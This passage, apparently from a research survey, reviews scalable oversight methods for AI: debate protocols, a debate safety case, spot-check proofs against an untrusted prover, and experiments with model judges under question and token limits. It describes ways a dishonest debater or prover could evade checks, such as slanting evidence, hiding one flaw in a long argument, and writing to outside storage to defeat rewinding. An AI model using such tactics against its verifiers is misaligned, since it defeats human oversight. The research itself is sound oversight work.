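Like earlier forms of debate, the protocol needs evenly matched debaters. When another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the protocol assumes debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model.

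### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random and continue the debate on it.

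Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, the claim is easy to check, as with the drug studies, because if it is false, a random pick from the 66 finds a bad paper at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. Bob can show from the numbers that the second version is harder to check, without reading any of the papers.

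Li and colleagues measure this dependence with fractional block sensitivity. In these examples, it is the average number of random checks needed to hit a false subclaim in the worst case. It is about 4 for a claim of 66 papers, 50 for a claim of 50 papers, and 99 for an argument that needs all 99 to be right. If an argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at most *ρ*, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

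With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so 300 debates would expose it more than 99 percent of the time. The full argument would contain 99³ = 970,299 basic claims. With a sensitivity of 50, the chance per debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. The guarantees hold for each question, not only on average, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly whatever the other does. Bob only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which one is false.

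Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can query human judgment but not inspect it. Any checker then needs to ask on the order of *ρᵈ* questions, even if it sees the whole argument and has Bob's honest help. This supports Barnes's objection, because a proof that needs every step still takes about as much work to check as before. Computer scientists have methods that take less work for ordinary programs, but these require access to the program's code, and nobody has the code for human judgment. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get around the limit by using what Bob knows.

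### A correct verdict can still carry a bias

All these protocols are designed to produce a correct verdict. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can reach a correct verdict and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but she also selects and slants her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge, who was never asked about the cause, may come away believing this claim even though nobody tested it.

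In the cross-examination protocol with uncertain judgments, Bob can successfully challenge a probability only if it is clearly wrong. Alice can therefore shift every probability slightly up to signal one hypothesis, or slightly down to signal the other. With *K* = 1, she can shift each by up to 1/2,400, about 0.04 percentage points, and her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. Each report reveals little, but the information grows in proportion to the number of steps, and after some millions of steps the direction of the bias could become clear.

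A judge who examines one disputed step cannot see such a pattern. Holland and colleagues therefore let Bob also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, where a consistent bias stands out from random errors. Their guarantee covers a shift of 1/2,400 only if the window includes at least 256 steps, so the judge would have to test hundreds of probabilities to settle one challenge. An honest Alice still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports this way wins less than 1 percent of the time. The check targets only this strategy, and Alice could look for others.

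### The gap in the safety case

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. It sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for an AI system that does research for the company that built it. The system works in a data center with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Debate training is supposed to make its answers correct nearly all the time.

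The developer cannot compare those answers with the truth, because people do not know it. The sketch's standard of comparison is instead an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge examine every branch. UK AISI assumes that this process would usually reach the right answer, although it would take far too much work to carry out. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers.

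Here the safety case depends on the absence of obfuscated arguments. The full process would eventually expose the false step in such an argument, but two debaters with limited computation might never find it. The developer therefore needs a proof that the chosen protocol, which UK AISI expected to be prover-estimator debate, prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. Because such a protocol only approximates the full process, the developer must also show that small changes in probabilities would not change the answers. UK AISI did not know how to support this claim and left the space for evidence blank.

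The protocol from Li and colleagues would give the developer a stronger proof, but it too needs stable arguments, meaning ones that tolerate small errors. UK AISI suggests that stability may matter more for usefulness than for safety, since prover-estimator debate would return no answer to a question that has no stable argument. The system's usefulness would then depend on how many research questions have stable arguments, which is still unknown.

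UK AISI concluded that developers could not yet make a strong case with the available techniques. Besides the blank space, it worried that debaters might avoid exploring good strategies during training and that people might make systematic mistakes when judging the final claims. It also pointed out that a prover could change a word's meaning between subclaims, as a debater in the physics experiments did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination can catch this by comparing a debater's answers across subclaims, but prover-estimator debate cannot. UK AISI hopes a future protocol will combine the two.

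## Spot checks on a single untrusted prover

Debate works only if one of two equally capable systems argues for the truth. A developer who has just one strong system, or who trusts neither debater, needs another way to check what the systems claim. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak verifier can question one powerful prover that may be lying. They call the exchange an interactive proof if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

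### How a random test exposes one wrong number

Zhang and colleagues use a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, gives the matrix *C*. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. The verifier instead picks a random list *t* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*, which takes about three million.

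If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. When the error is in column *k*, switching the *k*th number in the list between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of the two choices. After ten tests, each with a fresh list, a wrong *C* has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, and the verifier has done about 3 percent of the work of multiplying the matrices.

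The check takes little computation because the arithmetic makes a single error show up in half of all possible tests. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended this kind of reasoning to every problem in PSPACE, the same class that two debaters can settle. So for an ordinary program, a verifier can in principle do without the second debater.

### When the computation depends on an oracle

Shamir's method needs a complete mathematical description of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) opens with the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract, where a passage is correct if a human expert would approve it. The expert is an oracle, because the verifier can ask for a judgment but cannot inspect how the expert reaches it. No known formula connects the expert's views of clause 12 and clause 700, so the verifier cannot detect a false report about one clause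 by checking the others.

A proof method relativizes if it works with any oracle. Shamir's proof method does not relativize, but that of the original debate theorem does. Chen and colleagues explain the interest in debate partly by this difference, since adding a second prover restores the verification power that a single-prover system loses when an oracle is added.

Suppose a computation asks an oracle 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd, so that changing any one answer changes the output. A lying prover can pick a question at random, pretend that its answer is the opposite of the real one, and then behave exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. To reduce the chance of accepting the false output to 5 percent, it would have to ask the oracle 950 of the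 1,000 questions, no matter what else it asks the prover.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) built a general proof on computations of this kind in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. The proof was published at a cryptography conference in December 2025. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are as unrelated as coin flips. The paper proves that no proof system can handle every computation with such an oracle if the verifier asks only a vanishing share of the questions that the computation asks. Adding rounds of conversation or assuming that the liar has limited computing power doesn't remove this limit. In effect, when the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check essentially all of them.

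One way around the theorem is to have the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer, as Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) do in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. A laboratory might sign its test results, or a physician might sign their judgments of a medical record. The prover then shows that it holds a valid signature for every answer it used. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the older methods apply, even to a claim that needs every answer to be right. But someone has to trust the signer, and the signer has to answer every question, so this saves the verifier's time but not the expert's.

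Chen and colleagues consider an oracle whose answers all follow one polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the verifier can almost always expose a false one with a single question, by comparing the two at a random point from a very large range. However, the verifier must be able to ask for the polynomial's value at any point, including points that correspond to no real question. A database that someone has converted into a polynomial might allow this, but it is hard to see how a human expert could.

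### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

The other way to get around the theorem is to restrict the computation. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε*-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a passage is clear, 700 say yes, and the output is yes if more than 500 do. Reversing the output would require changing 200 votes, so the computation tolerates up to 199 wrong votes, or 19.9 percent.

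If the prover claims a false output for an *ε*-robust computation, more than a fraction *ε* of the answers behind it must be wrong. The verifier can look for one of them as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, writes down every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. Changing the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint would require breaking a cryptographic hash function.
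2. The prover shows that the computation really does produce the claimed output if it receives the listed answers. This step involves no oracle, so the verifier can use known methods to check it cheaply.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the list, has the prover reveal those entries, and asks the oracle the same questions.
4. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches.

The prover has to provide the fingerprint before the verifier chooses which answers to check. Otherwise, the prover could wait for that choice, get those answers right, and lie about the rest.

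Each random sample misses the wrong answers with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so *n* samples all miss them with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Chen and colleagues use 2/*ε* samples, which keeps this probability below about 14 percent. A verifier who wants more certainty can take more samples.

| Share of wrong answers that the output tolerates (*ε*) | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Samples for a 99.9% chance |
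|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 9 | 20 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 135 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the length of the computation. If *ε* is 5 percent, 59 samples are enough whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten billion. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but its verifier's running time grows with the length of the computation.

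### One wrong answer in a million

The last row of the table covers a single flaw hidden in a long argument. If one of a million answers is wrong, a verifier picking at random needs about three million picks for a 95 percent chance of finding it, because many picks land on answers it has already seen. A verifier that never picked the same answer twice would still have to read 950,000 for the same chance. Reading the whole list once would take a million questions and find the error for certain.

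A claim that needs every one of a million steps to hold is not robust, because changing one answer is enough to change the conclusion.

A long plan resembles the fragile claim when its steps depend on one another and nothing later would catch or make up for a mistake. Moving a company's records to a new system in a million operations, each starting from the result of the last, may fail because of a single bad operation. A campaign to vaccinate a million people, by contrast, still works if a few percent of the addresses are wrong.

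The danger is greater when early answers determine which questions come next. The definition of robustness accounts for this by requiring the computation to reach the same output even if an early answer is changed and the questions that follow from the changed answer are answered correctly. A chess plan will often fail this test. If an adviser misjudges one reply near the start, the recommendation can be wrong even if every later statement about the resulting positions is accurate.

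The number of false steps in a bad plan also depends on who made it. If a careless planner gets one step in twenty wrong, checking 59 randomly sampled steps will probably reveal an error. But if the plan needs every step, someone who wants it to fail has to falsify only one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes, but asking more people about each step does little against a liar. Suppose five people judge each of the million steps. A liar can still reverse the conclusion by changing three of the five million answers, all about the same step. The argument itself has to be redundant, so that its conclusion still holds if a step is false.

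They also argue that because people make mistakes anyway, an output that a few mistakes could change would not mean much. That is reasonable for a survey or a majority vote, but less so for their contract example, since every passage of a contract has to be correct and one bad clause can be expensive. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocol.

The protocol also requires a written procedure that turns the oracle's answers into the output, and a prover that can run it. As in debate, the claim that a pawn structure will lose in thirty moves fails this requirement, because no prover could finish the search. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody knows how to write down as a procedure are another open problem.

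### Saving and restoring the prover

Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI model may run on a computer that the verifier controls. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use that control to replace the fingerprint. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has settled on its list of answers and asks for, say, answer 17. It then restores the saved state and asks for answer 4,052. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so each reply depends only on the position requested, as if the model had written out the whole list in advance.

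The verifier also needs to read a few places in the proof that these answers lead to the claimed output, and it uses the same trick to do so. The guarantee doesn't depend on a hash function, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. The verifier reads the description of the computation only once. After that, each check takes time nearly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/*ε*.

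Rewinding protects the verifier only if it restores everything. A model that can write to a file or a server outside the saved state could record earlier questions there and use them to adjust its answers. Guan and colleagues state that their guarantee fails in that case.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that takes only six pixels of an image at a time and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of the answers matched a proposed digit. They varied the number of oracle gates, the places where the computation calls the classifier, from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million.

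The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, with medians between 74 and 80 at every computation size. This follows from the sampling formula, because these computations tolerated wrong answers in about 31 percent of cases, and at that level roughly 76 samples reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer to about one in two trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than a direct evaluation would and finished in 12 percent of the time. Below about seven million gates, running the computation directly would have been faster.

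This saving required extra work from the prover. For the larger computations, it took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, or 0.9 seconds instead of 16 milliseconds at the largest size. The ratio would probably be lower for realistic tasks, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance and each query was only a table lookup. If every query required running a large model or asking a person, the queries would take up most of the time in direct evaluation, and the prover's extra arithmetic would matter less.

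Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier did not need a prover for this test, because it could have sampled about as many sets of pixels itself and taken the majority answer. With a tolerance of 31 percent, about 81 percent of the classifier's answers agree on the right digit, so a verifier that sampled 76 sets would get the wrong majority less than once in ten million attempts. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and these computations did neither.

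The images were also favorable, because Guan and colleagues used the first 50 in the test set for which the smallest computation accepted the right digit and tolerated at least 12.5 percent wrong answers. The experiment provides little evidence about how many real oversight tasks are robust. It does show that the protocol runs and that the verifier needs about the same number of oracle queries regardless of the computation's size. But the verifier's running time grows roughly with the square root of that size, faster than in the theorem, because the implementation arranges the proof differently. The timings also assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time, whereas a large model would have to copy its state before every question.

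### Verifiers who carry out the check wrongly

In the protocols above, the human's answer defines what is correct, so the human cannot be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, instead make the person the verifier and allow for misread records and slips in arithmetic. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the person makes no mistake and the check catches the problem. It therefore passes with probability at most

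1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the organizer's conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates one. A random check done properly misses the violation 99 percent of the time. If the organizer does 90 percent of checks properly, the chance that a check misses it is at most 99.1 percent. To guarantee that the chance of accepting the schedule is below 5 percent, the organizer then needs 332 passed checks, compared with 299 if every check is done properly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the organizer has the energy for 20.

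The organizer's mistakes do more damage when the schedule is sound. If each mistake caused a false alarm, a perfect schedule would pass all 332 checks less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better than sampling at random, but a perfect schedule would still pass only about three times in 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues allow an organizer to follow up on suspicious entries instead of checking at random, but they give these follow-up questions no guaranteed weight as evidence, because the language model's replies may have steered the organizer toward them. If only one question in five is a random check, the number of rounds needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

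Small checks do better in the matrix example because each one has an even chance of catching an error anywhere in the product. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person with an exact calculator to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, aiming for at most 5 percent false acceptances and 10 percent false rejections. Multiplying the matrices directly would settle the question, but they assume the person does it properly only 93.8 percent of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2 percent of the time. With five random checks and the same total effort, a wrong product passes at most 3.3 percent of the time and a correct one at least 91.1 percent of the time. Four checks would let through too many wrong products, and six would reject too many correct ones.

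The comparison depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. If direct multiplication is only half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets. Nobody has measured how often people carry out such checks properly.

The same problem arises with the 59 samples that suffice when *ε* is 5 percent. If the person who answers the sampled questions makes a mistake 1 percent of the time and the verifier rejects after a single mismatch, an honest prover with a perfect list will fail about 45 percent of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches and take more samples to compensate. With 250 samples and up to six mismatches allowed, a false output would pass less than 4 percent of the time and a true one would fail less than 2 percent of the time.

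This remedy assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the prover cannot make them more common. Zhang and colleagues warn that a prover could give accurate answers in a form that is harder to check. An error rate measured on ordinary material would then underestimate the rate when someone is trying to deceive the verifier.

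## Model judges with few tokens or few questions

The sampling protocols assume that a reviewer who gets a correct answer to a check will draw the right conclusion from it. In 2026, Joey Marcellino tested this in debates judged by language models that could ask only a few factual questions. The judges made more mistakes with one or two questions than with none.

### Debates about three invented worlds

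Marcellino used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, and prepared 106 questions about them. Each question had a plausible wrong answer and a correct answer that depended on several facts. For each question, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other the wrong one.

The judge saw only the transcript, but it could ask an oracle whether the description supported an assertion. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description. It was instructed to answer yes if the description supported the assertion, no if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. Marcellino compared a 70B judge with an 8B one. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

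| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The rates for 20 questions come from 39 debates, and all the other rates come from 318, with three debates on each question. The 8B judge could not ask 20 questions because the text became too long for its context window.

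The 70B judge gave 6 wrong verdicts with no questions and 28 with one, a rise that is very unlikely to be chance. The 8B judge's rise from 59 wrong verdicts to 83 with two questions may well be real, but its smaller rises with one and five questions could easily be chance. The 70B judge's perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that it improved, because if its true error rate were still 5.3 percent, it would judge all 39 debates correctly about one time in eight.

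Asking questions could barely improve the 70B judge's accuracy, because it was right 98 percent of the time without them. The judge knew nothing about the worlds, so it must usually have been able to identify the liar from the transcripts alone. Marcellino suggests that a 70B model may be too weak to construct a convincing but subtly wrong argument. Against a better liar, the same judge would probably make more errors without questions, so asking them could improve its accuracy more.

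### How a few answers misled the judges

Marcellino then read the debates that a judge got right without questions and wrong with them. In about 60 percent of the 70B judge's cases, the oracle had denied a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. One judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text said that the Directorate had paid and did not mention a dispute. The oracle answered "no", which was fair if taken literally, since the text did not state that the payment was undisputed. But under the oracle's instructions, "no" meant that the text contradicted the claim, so it should have answered "not addressed". Its answer made the honest debater look like a liar.

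In about 80 percent of the cases for the 8B judge, the judge instead picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. This can happen, for example, with a debate question that asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Compact relative to its rival, the Confederacy. The wrong answer is that it weakened the Compact, partly because the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes. Even if the judge asks about the passes and the oracle says yes, the correct answer can still stand because it rests on other facts. The Compact learned to smelt iron and soon produced more of it than it had ever produced bronze, while the Confederacy lost 60 percent of its toll revenue.

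The oracle's false denials are a flaw in the experiment's design. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal to repeat the experiment with a better oracle and stronger models, accepts that the whole effect may be an artifact. A better oracle would probably remove much of the effect for the 70B judge. If false denials caused 60 percent of the errors added when the judge asked one question, removing those errors would leave 11 to 15 wrong verdicts out of 318, compared with 6 when the judge asked no questions. Chance might explain a difference that small.

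The other mistake is to give a correct answer too much weight, which no oracle can prevent. Willis's reader made the same mistake in chess, where White was ahead in material but had the worse position. Asking questions would not make a judge worse on average if it weighed each answer properly, because it could ignore irrelevant answers. These judges probably gave too much weight to the one or two facts they had confirmed. They also had to choose their questions without a critic to point them to an error.

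### Ten tokens or 8,192

A judge may have all the facts it needs but too few tokens to reason about them. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open-weight models judge answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. One run allowed 10 tokens for a one-word verdict, and another allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning first. Three models that always reason before answering took part only in the longer run, because they used up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

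For the other 13, the larger budget raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. More than half of that gain came from a single model with a billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 43.2 to 65.5 percent. Six of the 13 did worse with more tokens, including the most accurate judge, Phi-4, which fell from 89.6 to 87.2 percent.

The effect also depended on the subject. Of the 13 judges, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave short verdicts, and 8 were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

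The mathematics result is weak evidence about how well judges check long arguments, because the judges saw the correct answer. They could compare two numbers without reading the solution, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was wrong. For short verdicts, the judges also had instructions to look only at the final answer, so the two runs differed in more than their budgets.

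*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses with no reference answer, and compared their judgments with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge often has to verify intermediate steps. On knowledge and safety questions it helped little and sometimes hurt, and in some of the failures it had introduced irrelevant considerations.

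How much extra reasoning helps also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 72 to 84 percent agreement on which proofs should pass when it went from minimal to maximum reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro already reached 84 percent at its default setting. Giving it about four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost and changed ten of its 200 verdicts, but its agreement stayed at 84 percent.

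Longer reasoning can also increase the effect of misleading instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be strict, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small relative of Phi-4, fell from 87.6 to 75.7 percent with 8,192 tokens, but only from 88.2 to 86.9 percent with 10. Across six such instructions, three of the five judges tested varied more with the larger budget and two varied less, so the risk depends on the model.

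### When checking uses up the budget

Checking can also use tokens that a system needs to produce any answer. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 financial questions that each required several steps of arithmetic. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other first made a call to plan what to look up, then wrote an answer and ran an automatic check of the answer's sources, units and arithmetic. With larger budgets, it could also write more answers and repair faulty ones.

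Both systems had the same token limit per question, covering everything they read and wrote. Each token read counted as about a sixth of a token written, because reading costs less. With 500 tokens, neither system could answer any questions. With 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 180 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the planning system answered one. With 1,500 tokens, the planning system was ahead, with 24.0 percent correct to the single call's 20.6 percent. It stayed ahead at every larger budget, reaching about 44 percent to the single call's 40 percent.

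A simple example shows why the planning system did so badly at 1,000 tokens. Suppose an answer takes 800 tokens, including the question and evidence, and a plan uses 300. A single call can answer with 200 tokens left over, but the planning system has only 700 left after its plan, which is too few for an answer. The records fit this explanation, since at 1,000 tokens the system averaged 1.01 calls per question and almost never reached an answer. A system that answered first and used only leftover tokens for checking would avoid this problem, but Nolasque and colleagues did not test one.

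The lead at 1,500 tokens must have come from planning what to look up, not from verification. With that budget, the system could write only one answer and could not repair it, so a failed check could not correct a wrong answer. Repairs became possible at 3,000 tokens, yet the lead stayed between 3 and 5 percentage points throughout. The experiment therefore shows how much budget the planning system needed to work, but not how much the checks added.

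Even when checks fit into the budget, the tokens may do more good elsewhere. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways to spend a fixed total on mathematics problems. A model can write many solutions and take the most common answer, or write fewer and check each one several times. If a check takes *λ* times as many tokens as a solution, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost as much as

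*S*(1 + *λV*)

unchecked solutions. In the main experiment *λ* was 2 and *V* went up to 32, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

With Llama 3.1 8B, checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking eventually did 3.8 percent better than voting's best result, using 128 times the computation. Checking helped more on hard problems. These thresholds were measured on models that are now old. This type of voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for plans or proofs, where repeated votes by graders are votes on a verdict.

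### Choosing which answers to check

A checker's verdict should overturn an answer only if the verdict is more reliable than the evidence for that answer. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, calculated how reliable it has to be. They had small models solve each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics problems four times. An answer that three of the four attempts reached was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer that only one reached was right 9.7 percent of the time. The odds were therefore about 3.5 to 1 for the majority answer and 0.11 to 1 for the other, a ratio of about 32. A checker's approval should overturn such a majority only if the checker approves right answers more than 32 times as often as wrong ones.

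When the small models checked their own work, they approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, and acting on these checks lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the ratio was 47.5 and accuracy rose by 5.0 points. In one failed self-check, the model correctly quoted a rule that someone earns four dollars for each mowing after the first four, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

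GPT-OSS-120B is far larger than the models it was checking. In scalable oversight, the reviewer is weaker than the model it checks, so its verdicts may not be accurate enough. Agrawal and colleagues also did not test whether GPT-OSS-120B would have done better by solving the problems itself.

They saved calls by checking only when the four attempts disagreed, which skipped the check on 74 percent of the grade-school problems. On harder problems from an engineering entrance exam, it skipped only 10 percent, and 46 percent of those unchecked answers were wrong even though the attempts agreed.

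Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, instead trained a program to predict whether a check would correct an answer. The program uses signs such as the answer's length and whether the model ran out of tokens. On 1,319 grade-school problems, having the model check every answer left its accuracy at 93.4 percent, because the check made as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Checking only the 3 percent the program selected raised accuracy to 94.5 percent without making any correct answers wrong.

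Most of that gain came from 38 problems on which the model had run out of tokens. Checking raised its accuracy on these from 15.8 to 52.6 percent. On the other 1,281 problems, checking all of them lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.6 percent. Dip and colleagues do not claim that their program detects reasoning errors in general.

Giving the model more tokens for its first attempt worked about as well as selective checking. On 500 harder problems, selective checking reached 76.3 percent accuracy, while doubling the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens reached 76.0 percent and used 28 percent fewer tokens overall. Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting that limit before adding any checks. On a test of common sense, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 percent.

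A reviewer can also vary how thorough the check is. In Jenq and Shen's *BudgetVerify* (2026), a program decides whether a financial answer gets no check, a light check for obvious slips, or a fresh solution to compare it with. For all six models tested, accuracy rose quickly with the first added checks, then leveled off as the checks took more compute. Checking selectively sometimes did better than solving every problem again, perhaps because the second solution sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

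On long tasks, a judge with limited compute has to choose which steps to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent completed 76.6 percent of its tasks when a verifier compared possible actions only near the end of the work, at 4 percent of the steps. When the verifier compared actions every five steps, it made about five times as many checks, covering 21 percent of the steps, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks, 75.0 percent. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that a method that chose which intermediate steps to check solved 51.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems with 54 calls to a verifier, while checking every step solved 45.0 percent with 64 calls.

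None of these experiments included an author who was trying to get a false answer accepted. Jenq and Shen's program considers the model's stated confidence and whether it has supplied a formula and evidence. A liar could supply all three to avoid a thorough check, but this would not help them avoid random checks.

### A cap on one call and a cap on the total

Nolasque and colleagues limited the total number of tokens for each question, so every token used for planning left one fewer for the answer. If the limit had applied only to each call, planning in a separate call would not have reduced the tokens available for the answer, but it also would not have let any single call work on the problem for longer.

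Many short calls cannot always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a puzzle about a network containing two separate paths. A solver must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point, and it can ask only which points are next to a given point. For paths of length *L*, *L* − 1 questions are always enough, but a solver that asks at most (*L* − 2)/2 is right exactly half the time. At length 60, these limits are 59 and 29 questions. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave such puzzles to reasoning models, a majority vote among runs that were too short did not help. For networks with forks, they show that the number of short runs needed for a vote to work can grow exponentially with the number of forks.

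Several short calls can solve the puzzle if each one passes its notes to the next. The first could follow the path for 29 questions and record where it stopped, the second could continue from there, and the third would need only one more question. Voting loses this progress because every run starts from the beginning.

Experiments with language models support the distinction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on long step-by-step tasks and found that a single chain of reasoning did better than a vote among short answers that used the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the reverse on mathematics problems. With a total of 16,000 tokens, several separate attempts did better than one that the model had to keep extending. The separate attempts were probably long enough to finish a problem, unlike the short runs in the path puzzle.

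Raising the token cap does not always increase total token use. When Dip and colleagues doubled the cap on grade-school problems, average use fell slightly, from 1,180 tokens to 1,157, because fewer attempts ran out and needed another call to extract an answer. Comparing caps can also exaggerate savings, because a judge may not use all the tokens it is allowed. Laddha and colleagues calculate that a 10-token verdict takes nearly 800 times less compute than a reasoned one, but this assumes that the reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens and ignores the compute needed to read the question.

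A reviewer with many cases can also work under a cap on average compute per case, using little on easy cases and more on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning, and trained a program to decide which cases needed it. On cases like those in its training data, the program was as accurate as reasoning on every case, with about half the compute. Such a program can exceed its limit if later cases require more reasoning than the training cases did. A more cautious version stayed within the limit when tested on such cases, but its verdicts were less accurate.

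## A weak judge helped by a stronger critic

The judges in Marcellino's debates had to decide for themselves which facts to check, and often picked ones that did not matter. A critic as capable as the author could do the searching and give the judge one specific thing to check. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and how much it helps depends largely on what the judge lacks.

### From hidden stories to visible problems

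Debate helped most clearly when the judge was missing information. In the story-reading experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who had not read the story chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates between people, compared with 74 percent of consultancies. Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, the two methods did not differ detectably, partly because GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers.

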